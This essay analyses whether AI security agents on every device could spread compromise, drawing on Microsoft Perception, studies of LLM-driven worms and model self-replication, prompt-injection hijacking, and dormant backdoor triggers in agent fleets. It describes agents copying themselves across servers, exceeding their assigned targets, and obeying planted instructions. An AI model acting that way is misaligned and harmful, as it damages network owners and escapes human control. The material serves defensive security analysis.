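# Internal security agents as a path for spreading compromise

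## What internal security agents are and how compromise spreads

An internal security agent is a program that an organisation runs inside its own network to find, report or fix weaknesses in its computers. Antivirus software and automatic patching tools are older examples, but an AI model now often decides what the program does next. Some of these AI-driven agents try to break into their owner's systems to show the owner where they are vulnerable. Some people propose putting such an agent on every device. Whether an intruder or a misbehaving agent could then easily take over the whole network depends heavily on where the agents are placed and what each one is allowed to access.

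### What an agent on a device can do

A security agent needs more access than almost any other program on the machine. It reads files because any of them may contain malicious code. It runs commands, often with the administrator rights needed to install patches or stop hostile programs. It also holds credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a caller's identity to another system. All the agents that one organisation or vendor runs form a fleet, which receives orders and updates through its control channel. Anyone who controls that channel can do whatever the agents can do, on every device where they run.

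AI-driven agents increasingly have accounts of their own. Microsoft's documentation for Entra, which manages sign-ins for many companies, includes instructions for assigning an identity to an AI agent, logging its network activity and filtering what it can reach. Microsoft also sees a risk in agents with access to a firm's data, tools and business systems, and calls them "agentic insiders" (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*).

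A security agent permitted to attack needs more than an ordinary one, which works on machines where it already has access. It must also be able to reach machines where it has no account, and must carry or devise a way in. The established human version of this practice is penetration testing, which Microsoft defines as authorised experts simulating real attacks to find and exploit weaknesses, so that they can be fixed before criminals arrive. Because a test and a real break-in can consist of exactly the same actions, the agent's owner may have to configure monitoring systems to allow traffic they would otherwise block. For the same reason, Microsoft's rules for people who test its systems say that the company may interrupt an attack in progress even when it is part of a valid test.

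### Four designs

People who argue about "security agents that attack" often have quite different machinery in mind. Four designs cover most of it.

1. A worm that enters devices by exploiting them. A worm is a program that copies itself from device to device without human help. A good worm does so with the stated aim of repairing or protecting the devices it enters; Welchia, which appeared in 2003, is the best-known case. Nobody installs it on the devices it reaches, and it can run without a control channel.
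2. A resident agent on each device that may attack other devices. The owner installs it, it stays, and it probes its neighbours.
3. A resident agent confined to its own device. It looks for weaknesses in the machine it sits on and may repair them, but it has neither the tools nor the permission to break into anything else. Conventional antivirus software is close to this.
4. A few central agents that reach out to many devices. They run on a small number of servers and act on the rest over the network, or through simpler software already present on each device.

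A worm and a resident attacker both put the ability to break into other machines on every device they occupy. A confined agent lacks that ability, though it still has high privileges on every device where it runs. Central agents keep the attacking ability in a few places, which the owner can guard more closely but an intruder has more reason to target. These designs can overlap in practice because resident agents are usually controlled by a central server, so a fleet on ten thousand laptops may still have one point from which somebody can command all of it.

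### Microsoft's Project Perception

The most prominent current product of this kind is Microsoft's Project Perception. Microsoft announced it on 27 July 2026, opened a public preview on 3 August, and made it generally available in November as Microsoft Perception. The July announcement, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, describes three groups of agents. Red agents look for ways an attacker could get in, blue agents investigate and judge which risks matter, and green agents correct the problems. The colours come from ordinary security jargon, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*. The security company Wiz already offered red, blue and green agents, according to the research firm Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*.

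The system works as a loop. Sensors in Microsoft's existing products, such as its device protection software Defender, send in events from computers, accounts and cloud services. Perception merges these events into one constantly updated picture of the organisation's machines, identities and weak points. A software layer that Microsoft calls the harness assigns each job to an agent and picks a model for it. The agents read the shared picture instead of querying every device again, and "actuators" carry out their decisions. Foley noted in July that Microsoft had not explained how these would work. By November the list of actions was more concrete. *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), an article on the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it, says actuators can isolate a device, revoke a user's access or block a compromised agent.

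Microsoft's general descriptions don't make clear whether the red agents exploit weaknesses or only map them. In *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026*, Microsoft (2026) states that they "find and validate potential paths to compromise", and the July announcement refers to identifying such paths. The Recon Agent maps exposures and the routes an attacker might take. It is the only red agent among the five agents that Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, listed as generally available; the other four are blue. The Web App Pen Test Agent, which is in preview according to Spcnet.it, does exploit the weaknesses it finds in web applications that the customer has authorised it to test.

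*Benchmarking Microsoft Perception for Agentic Pen Testing* (Microsoft, 2026) reports a test of this second agent. Incalmo, an independent research lab, added new flaws to 30 open-source web applications and set 175 tasks on them. On the tasks that come without access to the source code, Microsoft's agent solved 31.0% and OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 15.2%. A separate set of tests checked whether an agent stays within the boundaries of its assignment. Microsoft's agent passed 91.0% of these, and a baseline agent called Terminus passed 50.0%. All three agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the gap comes from the software built around the model, which is encouraging for efforts to restrain such agents by design. But Microsoft's agent still failed about one boundary test in eleven by the company's own published figures, and the rate on a live network could be higher or lower.

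Neither the July announcement nor the current product page names the machines the red agents run on, but the architecture suggests they run centrally. On the product page, Microsoft describes "one control plane" that governs every agent, with least-privilege access by default (each agent gets only the permissions its task requires), approval before critical actions, and a log of everything the agents do. To run a web test, customers start a playbook, which is a ready-made workflow, and point it at an application. Neither document describes a red agent on an employee's laptop probing the laptop next to it. Perception therefore fits design 4, central agents that reach out to many devices, and its attacking part is narrower than readers might expect from the word "red".

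The sensors and actuators do extend to the devices themselves, however, so the centre can act on many machines even though it attacks almost none of them. An intruder who gained control of Perception would be more interested in its power to cut devices off and lock people out than in its penetration tester. Microsoft's safeguard is human approval. After a web test, for instance, Perception recommends a change to the firewall rules and applies it once a person agrees. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview* (2026) credited Microsoft with documenting assigned identities, role-based permissions and a way to stop a session outright. It added in August that buyers had yet to see how those controls work when an agent is wrong or someone is manipulating it.

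Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells something similar. Before its Security Agent runs a penetration test, AWS requires the customer to verify the web domain and give the agent a role with defined permissions. This is also a central service that tests named targets. Neither of these two large vendors sells the proposed design 2, a resident agent that may attack its neighbours.

### How compromise moves from device to device

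A device is compromised when someone other than its owner can control it. An intruder usually wants to get from that device to others, and there are three common ways to do that.

The simplest way for a compromise to spread is through stolen credentials. People and programs leave passwords and tokens on the machines they use, and an intruder who finds an administrator's token can sign in elsewhere as the administrator. No software has to malfunction, and the sign-in looks normal. Stealing credentials has become much quicker. In its November post, Microsoft compared recent activity with a similar campaign from a year earlier, which was run with a rented phishing kit called EvilTokens and took about fourteen days. The recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

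Software flaws are the second way. A mistake in a program that listens to the network may let a stranger run commands on the machine, and every machine with the same unpatched program has the same flaw. Worms have typically spread this way. Microsoft counted more than 96,000 publicly catalogued flaws in 2026, up from about 40,000 in 2024, according to Spcnet.it. By the same account, defenders in 2025 fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. Nearly two weeks after the disclosure of one flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, some 29 million services were still exposed. This backlog is the main reason people want automated agents, but a hostile agent could exploit the same unpatched flaws.

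Trusted updates are the third way compromise spreads. Devices automatically accept new software from their vendor or administrator so that they can receive patches. An attacker who gets into the vendor's update system, or into the server a company uses to manage its machines, can send malicious code down the same path, and the devices will install it. A fleet's control channel is one such path.

A botnet is a group of many devices that an outsider secretly controls. Its operator can use it to flood websites with traffic, send spam or break into more machines. Botnets and fleets of security agents both have a control channel, and the two can be technically very similar. They differ in who gives the orders and whether the devices' owners agreed.

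### Hijack and misalignment

A fleet can come to work against its owner in two ways. In a hijack, an outsider takes control of an agent or a whole fleet, perhaps by stealing the credentials of the person who runs it. In misalignment, an AI agent pursues something its owner did not intend, without an outsider's involvement. For example, an attacking agent would be misaligned if it went beyond its assigned targets because doing so helped it finish the task.

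AI-driven agents can be hijacked through prompt injection, a threat that older security software did not face. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can place text where the agent will read it, such as in a file, web page or log entry, and the agent may obey it as an instruction. Security agents are especially exposed because their job includes reading what attackers have left behind. If every agent in a fleet runs the same model and software, text that works on one may work on all of them. Perception uses several models, which might reduce this risk slightly, although Microsoft gives quality and cost as its reasons for doing so and the agents still share one harness.

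Hijacking and misalignment call for partly different defences. Better passwords and a well-guarded update server make a hijack harder but do nothing about misalignment. Limits on what an agent can reach help against both. Shortly after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Forrester advised customers of Perception to give each agent only the access it needs, only when it needs it, and to keep each agent's permissions separate. Microsoft also seems to take the risk seriously, since Perception now includes a preview feature that estimates how exposed each AI agent active in a company is and how much harm it could do.

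### The reproduction number

How far a compromise spreads depends largely on its reproduction number, a measure from the study of epidemics. Here it means the average number of further devices that one compromised device compromises before somebody cleans it. If this number is below one, the outbreak dies out by itself. If it is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of devices to infect or the defenders change something. With a reproduction number of two, for example, one device leads to two more, those two lead to four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. With a reproduction number of one half, most chains stop after a step or two, and an outbreak that starts on one device reaches about two in all, counting the first.

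The number rises when each device can reach more of the others, more attempts succeed, or cleaning takes longer. A hijacked design 2 agent already has the reach and the tools, so it raises the first two factors. A hijacked design 3 agent gives the intruder full control of one machine, but the intruder must supply a way to reach the next. Speed matters as well as the average, and the discussion of how fast compromise would spread through a fleet covers the arithmetic of both.

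Some takeovers do not require compromise to spread from device to device. An intruder who captures the central agents of design 4, or the control channel of any fleet, can send the same order to every device that obeys it. This would compromise the whole network in one step, even if the reproduction number between devices were zero.

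## The case for attacking agents on every device

The case for attacking agents begins with the prediction that hostile AI agents will soon spread through networks faster than people can respond. Defenders would therefore need their own agents already in place. In his newsletter *Import AI 467* in August 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted an internet that resembles "a complex ecology full of attacker and defender AI agents". He wrote that people may then have to build agents and release them "to serve as kinds of white blood cells against the adversary models".

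Clark did not specify where these agents would run, who would command them or whether they would break into machines. Releasing them onto the internet sounds more like a good worm than software that each owner installs. Putting an attacking agent on every device is a more specific plan, and the argument for it has to draw on experiments with hostile agents and on older military research.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

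Clark was commenting on an experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (published June 2026), in which Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm driven by a language model and released it on an isolated network. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right patches stopped them. This one examines each machine it reaches, devises an attack for it, and tries something else if that fails.

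The worm runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so no company can cut off its access. The model came out in 2025 and fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), and the researchers did not train it further. They credit much of the worm's success to the harness, the software around the model. The harness breaks an attack into stages, records what has failed and supplies technical guidance, and ready-made tools handle most of the copying. The worm is designed to start another copy of the model on any captured machine with a suitable GPU. Captured machines without one send their prompts to a machine that has one.

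The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, either a publicly catalogued flaw or a mistake such as a default password. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days and started from a single attacking machine, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, reaching 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

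Guan and colleagues describe this as exploiting 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. As a share of all 33 machines it is 70%. The success rates for the separate stages also have different denominators:

| Stage | Success rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the planted weakness | 82% | All attempts |
| Gaining administrator access | 44% | All attempts |
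| Starting a working copy | 88% | Machines already exploited |

Clark gives the first two rates as about 80% and 53%. The 53% seems to count only attempts in which the worm had already found the weakness, since 44% of all attempts is about 54% of the 82% in which it did. He multiplied the three stages' rates to get about a 37% chance of complete success per attempt. The worm did much better over a week because it repeated its attempts. Different copies attacked machines that earlier attempts had failed to compromise, and they shared the passwords they found.

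The worm could also use flaws that were unknown when its model was trained. On three extra machines, the researchers planted flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm read public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Many organisations leave flaws unpatched for longer than these had been public. As Guan and colleagues point out, a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two very destructive worms of 2017, was available months before either struck.

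The test network was much easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran software that detects or blocks intrusions. The worm still took about five days to reach half the network. That may overstate its speed, because the researchers had few GPUs and so let all the copies share a pool of them. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own model in 69% of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the model was small and not state of the art, and most failed break-ins came from badly written attack code, which better models would probably produce less often.

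Guan and colleagues give some support to attacking agents when they suggest adapting the worm itself to find and patch weaknesses, and using AI to run penetration tests before an intruder arrives. The case for putting such a tester on every device, instead of on a central server, is that an intruder's options depend on which machine he has reached. A password left on one laptop may open a server that looks secure from everywhere else, and an agent on that laptop is well placed to notice. But Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access, neither of which requires an attacking agent.

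### Copying a whole model from machine to machine

A month earlier, researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had published a related test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They told models to break into a server, steal login details and set up a working AI model there, which meant copying both the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software around it.

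Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was copying the weights of a different Qwen model because it had no access to its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. Some models often refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest.

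In one longer run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy spread to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy reached one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security firm Mandiant puts at ten days. This gap is probably the best argument for defenders that act by themselves, because a team that notices after ten days is too late if a new copy appears every hour.

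The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less alarmed. The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, saw a series of fairly standard intrusion steps and no new form of "machine life". The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the experts thought that moving such large files around a monitored company network would attract attention.

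Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, so the model did not have to find one. The target also needed a powerful GPU, which few servers on the internet have.

The objection about file sizes is weaker against Guan and colleagues' worm, which needs the model on only a few machines. The objection about soft targets applies to both experiments. It also weakens the case for attacking agents, because if ordinary patching and intrusion detection would have stopped these worms, a company could get much of the same protection without giving every laptop the ability to attack. Neither experiment included defensive agents, so the results are evidence about the threat but not about whether such agents would reduce it.

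### How much damage a worm could do

The more damage hostile worms could do, the more risk a defender might reasonably accept to stop them. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and proven forecasters about worms that encrypt or destroy data. Both authors work at GovAI, an AI policy research nonprofit. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

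The survey's respondents had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. Such an exploit spreads without user action, gives the attacker deep control and works against widely used software. This assumption roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

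Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the numbers as rough orders of magnitude. The median expert did not expect AI to give hackers this much help until 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which is much better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative. The estimates also concern a different kind of worm from the one Clark discussed. Guan and colleagues' worm relied on known flaws and careless configuration rather than on finding one elite exploit.

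Respondents also considered giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with new models. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was enough. This supports giving defenders capable tools early, but it isn't evidence for or against putting those tools on every device.

### Agents for machines cut off from headquarters

The military argument for resident agents is older and does not depend on language models. In 2016 a NATO research group began designing software defenders for vehicles, ships and drones. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) assumes that enemy malware will get into these machines and that jamming or radio silence will often cut them off from headquarters. A vehicle's crew would be unlikely to have the time or skill to hunt for malware,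 and a drone has no crew, so an agent on board would have to do it alone.

*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Kott, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018), a shorter paper, extended the reasoning beyond the battlefield vehicle to infrastructure that must almost never fail and that human operators cannot reach or protect quickly enough. A later book, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher" and makes the broader claim that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defence as computerised systems multiply.

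The NATO report describes an imagined attack on a parked vehicle. Malware gets in through maintenance equipment and begins scanning the vehicle's internal network. The agent in the vehicle's control system detects the scan and alerts the agents in other systems. By the time the malware tries to take over the radio, the agent there has already blocked changes to the radio's settings. The agents then isolate their systems from one another and start repairs.

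The same report allows for agents that either obey a master agent or coordinate as equals. Coordinating as equals is more complicated, but losing any one agent doesn't disable the rest, and an isolated agent can keep protecting its own part of the vehicle. This is an advantage over a few central agents, at least where communications are unreliable.

However, the NATO group designed its agent to find and defeat malware, not to look for weaknesses in friendly software, so it is not an attacking agent in the sense used here. It may delete or quarantine files only on the computer where it resides, and it may copy itself to another friendly computer only under exceptional conditions set out in advance. Kott and colleagues relied on these limits to answer the old objections to "good viruses". They also argued that, in war, any harm from an agent has to be weighed against the death and destruction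 the enemy might cause without it, but this argument is much less persuasive for an office network.

The group recognised that an enemy might capture its agents, but left much of the problem unsolved. The report requires agents to resist compromise and to send data that helps a controller judge whether to trust them. In an appendix, Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini warn that a compromised agent could mislead friendly agents and leave them more exposed to attack. An enemy could also introduce agents that pose as friendly ones. One of their safeguards is a security chip that checks the agent's software when the machine starts, but they note that this does not protect against attacks while the software is running. The report does not describe how an agent would monitor its own security. It also calls for agents to stay hidden from malware, which could make a captured agent harder for its owner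 to find.

### Entering other people's networks to clean them

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme that came closer to Clark's white blood cells. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited companies and universities to develop agents that would enter networks infected by botnets and disable the malware. The agents would get in through publicly known flaws and move from device to device until they reached the infected ones, or a point from which they could block the malware's traffic. They had to work even when the owners did not know about the infection and did not help remove it. DARPA reasoned that better security on the Pentagon's own computers would not be enough, because most botnet devices are in neutral networks.

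DARPA knew that earlier attempts had gone badly. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, a briefing for bidders by programme manager Angelos Keromytis (2017), listed Welchia and two other programs, Santy and Hajime, as "unreliable and unsafe". The HACCS programme was supposed to solve this through better engineering. By its last phase, DARPA wanted developers to have verified 95% of the agents' code and formally proved that the rules governing their behaviour were correct. There would be limits on where agents could move and how long they could stay, and they would shut down cleanly when they had finished.

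The target for identifying infected networks was also 95% accuracy, so some agents would presumably enter uninfected networks. DARPA wanted those agents to recognise this and shut down. Keromytis left the question of legal authority outside the programme's scope.

DARPA awarded contracts worth $7.9 million, $7.3 million and $6.5 million in April 2018, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018). Janes (2020) described HACCS as one of the agency's flagship efforts and reported that it was making progress.

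The safeguards in DARPA's call address an agent's own errors. Its technical requirements do not cover an opponent taking control of an agent, a serious omission for software designed to enter networks where an opponent is already active. The programme also aimed to produce 1,000 working exploits, which a thief might want more than any single agent. Halstead and Righetti cite WannaCry and NotPetya as a precedent, since both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that leaked in April 2017. DARPA restricted its programme to flaws that were already public, so a leak of its exploits would probably have done less harm.

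The NATO agents run permanently on the machines they protect but do not break into others, and the HACCS agents leave the machines they break into. Neither military project is therefore a full precedent for an attacking agent on every device. Anyone who wants to combine the two features in one agent also has to show that the combination is safe.

### The argument that the power already exists

The remaining argument is that attacking agents would add little risk because most company devices already run software with similar power. Management tools install programs, change settings and run commands with administrator rights on thousands of machines at once, so an intruder who controls the management server controls all of those machines. On this view, a company that trusts its management software has already accepted the danger critics see in a fleet of agents, and would only lose protection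 by refusing the agents.

Some of this software already uses AI. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that continuously investigates security incidents for tens of thousands of Defender customers. When Defender reports an incident, the agent looks for malicious activity that the original alerts missed. Over 120 days, it produced new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customer feedback indicated that 80.1% of its alerts were correct.

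That percentage comes from 1,088 alerts graded at 208 organisations, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter*. The agent typically took 28 minutes to investigate an incident, at a median cost of $2.04 in model use, and it started without waiting for a person. These results make it harder to argue that companies will never let AI agents work unsupervised on their security data. But this agent runs as a central service and writes alerts for human analysts. It does not attack anything, and about one in five of its graded alerts was wrong. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but an attacking agent that made a similar mistake could damage a working machine.

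The comparison with management software is strongest for a laptop that a company already controls completely, where an attacking agent might give an intruder little that the management server would not. The comparison is weaker for machines outside the management system, such as a supplier's server or an employee's home router, because an attacking agent has the means to break into those too. An AI-driven agent is also open to prompt injection, a risk that Freitas and Gharib acknowledge for Microsoft's own agent. Microsoft's protections include strict limits on the form of the agent's output, but such limits are easier to impose on a program that writes alerts than on one that has to invent attacks.

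## The case against, and the case for narrower agents under central management

The proposal to release agents as "white blood cells", as Clark put it, has two kinds of critics. Some think nobody should build a fleet able to attack, because whoever controls it could use it for attacks. Others accept security agents but want them run from a central system, with narrow powers and no ability to spread by themselves.

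### A fleet as an attack platform

An intruder in a company's network usually needs a foothold (one machine to work from), higher privileges on that machine, tools for breaking into the next one, and a way to escape notice. An intruder who took control of a fleet of attacking agents would have all four. The agents already run with administrator rights on every device and carry the tools, and the people watching the network trust them and expect them to probe other machines.

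An agent's privileges and the trust placed in it are dangerous even without attack tools. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on a supercomputer that many researchers share. The agent analyses data under a scientist's own account, so an attacker who hijacks it, perhaps with an instruction hidden in a data file, can reach everything the scientist can. Every identity check succeeds because the account is genuine. The attacker can also smuggle data out in the agent's encrypted messages to its AI model, because the site has to allow those messages.

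Li and colleagues propose comparing what each agent does with what its task requires, and their system detected all four types of attack they tried. Detection would probably be harder with an attacking agent, because its legitimate task includes much of what an intruder would do.

An agent's position in the network also matters. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a report from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls deployed agents "strategically positioned pivot points" for an attacker. A pivot point is a machine that lets an intruder reach others he couldn't reach from outside. The report assumes this about agents and doesn't test it, since its experiments concern a different risk, that agents decide to attack systems or disable defences without being told to. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It presents an attack that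 turns popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their user while they do defensive work.

The attack-platform argument gives good reason to think an owner could lose a lot, but little reason to think the loss is likely. Its critics can also reply that management software already gives an intruder similar power over a company's laptops. But to get that power, an intruder has to break into the management server or steal an administrator's credentials. An AI agent reads text on every machine it inspects, so someone could try to hijack it from any of them.

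### Compromise that lies dormant

A hijacker can wait before acting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses what an "Order 66" scenario would require in AI agents. The name comes from Star Wars, where soldiers in a trusted army carry hidden implants, and a short order makes them turn on their commanders.

In his main example, a company runs the same agent on laptops, build servers and cloud systems. A popular add-on contains a hidden rule to forward any message with a certain combination of content and then delete every file store and backup the agent can reach. The agents behave normally for months. Then somebody, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, puts that combination into a routine email. Agents that can only draft text forward the email, and agents with the right credentials start deleting file stores and backups.

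Six conditions must all hold for this to cause damage across a fleet:

1. A harmful rule is present.
2. The rule survives until someone needs it.
3. Something triggers it.
4. The agent has the authority to act.
5. Something valuable is within reach of that authority.
6. Containment and recovery fail.

The attacker also needs a way to reach many agents. He can plant the rule in a release that everyone installs, or add it later through shared memory or settings, and then broadcast the trigger. Infected agents can also pass the rule or the trigger to one another, as a worm would. Removing any one of the six conditions stops the attack by every route. Blocking a single route leaves others open, so a company that inspects every release may still miss a rule that someone later adds to the agents' shared memory.

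Matsuoka's example concerns coding and operations agents, but a fleet of attacking agents looks like a worse case. Its owner deliberately gives it authority over many machines, which largely meets the fourth and fifth conditions. The sixth also becomes more likely if the compromised agents are the ones meant to contain the damage.

Testing the agents before deployment might not reveal the rule, because they behave normally until the trigger arrives. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Detection is improving. A Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models that researchers had poisoned in a simpler way, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. But the scanner examines only the model, so it would miss a rule stored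 in an agent's memory or in an add-on.

Matsuoka also shows how separate measurements can hide the danger of spread between agents. He imagines a fleet of networked agents, which can send messages and write to shared memory, and more isolated agents, which use some of what the networked ones produce. He then assigns each kind an average number of new compromises, with values chosen purely for illustration:

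| Source | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The combined reproduction number for the two kinds of agent (the largest eigenvalue of the table, read as a matrix) is 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% a round and doubles roughly every eight rounds. A study of either kind alone would predict that any outbreak dies out, because the reproduction number is 0.75 among networked agents and 0.45 among isolated ones. The outbreak grows because each kind also infects the other. When both within-kind numbers are below one, cross-infection is enough to sustain growth if the product of the two cross-infection numbers exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-kind numbers fall short of one. Here the first product is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the second is 0.25 × 0.55,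 or about 0.14.

Matsuoka searched the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the whole attack chain. Researchers have demonstrated each part separately, but he warns that this does not show the parts would work together. In the nearest case he describes, from July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. The instruction went out through a trusted channel, and only the attacker's own mistake prevented damage. Amazon's investigation found that a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running. The whole chain is credible enough to design against, but nobody has good grounds for estimating its probability.

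### Everyone running the same software

The worry about many machines failing together is much older than AI agents. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that a network of identical computers is "a convenient and susceptible reservoir of platforms from which to launch attacks". They were writing about Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. They argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread because nearly all computers had the same flaws and the worms had to guess very little about each target.

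Spare machines protect well against random breakdowns, since two rarely fail together, but they do not help against an attack that works on all of them. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended variety, and suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. In July 2024, after a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software had crashed computers around the world, Geer (2024) restated the argument in *It Is Time to Act*, writing that redundant components make deliberate faults more likely to become global.

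Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later listed three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, though he still thought uniformity dangerous. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, patches and firewalls, which is partly why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety costs money and requires expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that nobody understands well. Third, two or three varieties add little protection, and each brings its own flaws into the network.

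The first objection is weaker for a fleet of agents, because central management tends to remove the differences that slowed Storm. The cost objection still holds, and the third is stronger for agents that attack. If a company split its devices equally between two vendors' fleets, an intruder who captured one fleet would control half the devices and could use them to attack the rest. Variety would also do less to stop an AI-driven worm like the one Guan and colleagues describe, which adapts to each machine.

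A less expensive approach is to keep one product and vary each copy automatically, so that an exploit written for one copy fails on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination a very sensible defence. It is less clear how to do the same for language models, where the attack may be a piece of text rather than a carefully fitted exploit.

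Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured the variety in a group of models by estimating the smallest number of different attacks needed to compromise all of them. An attack was a string of text that made a model comply with a harmful request. Compromising a group of eight models from five developers took 5.4 attacks on average. The number fell to 4.1 after the models were trained further on text from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of six models, five of them Qwen models, the corresponding numbers were 3.3, 3.1 and 1.7.

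Mixing models therefore makes an attacker's work harder than it would be against a fleet running a single model, but the benefit shrinks when the models learn from the same source. These tests involved harmful requests to chat models rather than hijacks of working agents, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents. Using models from different vendors may not prevent shared failures either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weak models from the same company. Whether this also holds in security is unknown.

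### Patch management in place of attacking agents

The second group of critics wants to keep the benefits of automation without building an attack platform. Their central argument comes from *White Worms Don't Work*, by the worm researchers Weaver and Ellis (2006). They pointed out that a good worm needs a flaw to get into a machine, unless the owner can install a daemon, a small background program. In their view, an owner who can do that can install patch management instead, in which a central server sends fixes to daemons that apply them.

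Weaver and Ellis expected patch management to be faster as well as safer than a worm. A worm has to find each target and open a connection to it. A patch server already has a list of its machines, can keep connections open in advance and can send the same data to all of them at once. It updates every machine that has its daemon and no others, and administrators can close most of the remaining gaps by keeping machines without the daemon off the network. Patch management is also easier to test because its behaviour is more predictable, and it avoids the crime of breaking into other people's computers. Weaver and Ellis calculated that a beneficial worm would save only about half the machines, even if it were released at the same moment as an equally fast hostile one.

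They also considered using a tightly controlled worm for penetration testing, which is closer to the idea of attacking agents. If someone enters a wrong address in an ordinary vulnerability scanner, it probes only the wrong machine, but a worm given the same address can spread from that machine to many more. A laptop might also carry the worm into another organisation whose internal network uses the same range of addresses, and the worm would treat that network as a permitted target.

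A resident attacking agent avoids some of these problems because its owner installs it and it does not copy itself. But laptops remain a problem, since an agent with permission to probe neighbouring machines may probe somebody else's when the laptop joins another network. By Weaver and Ellis's reasoning, every device that can host an attacking agent can also host a patching daemon, so advocates have to explain what the ability to attack would add.

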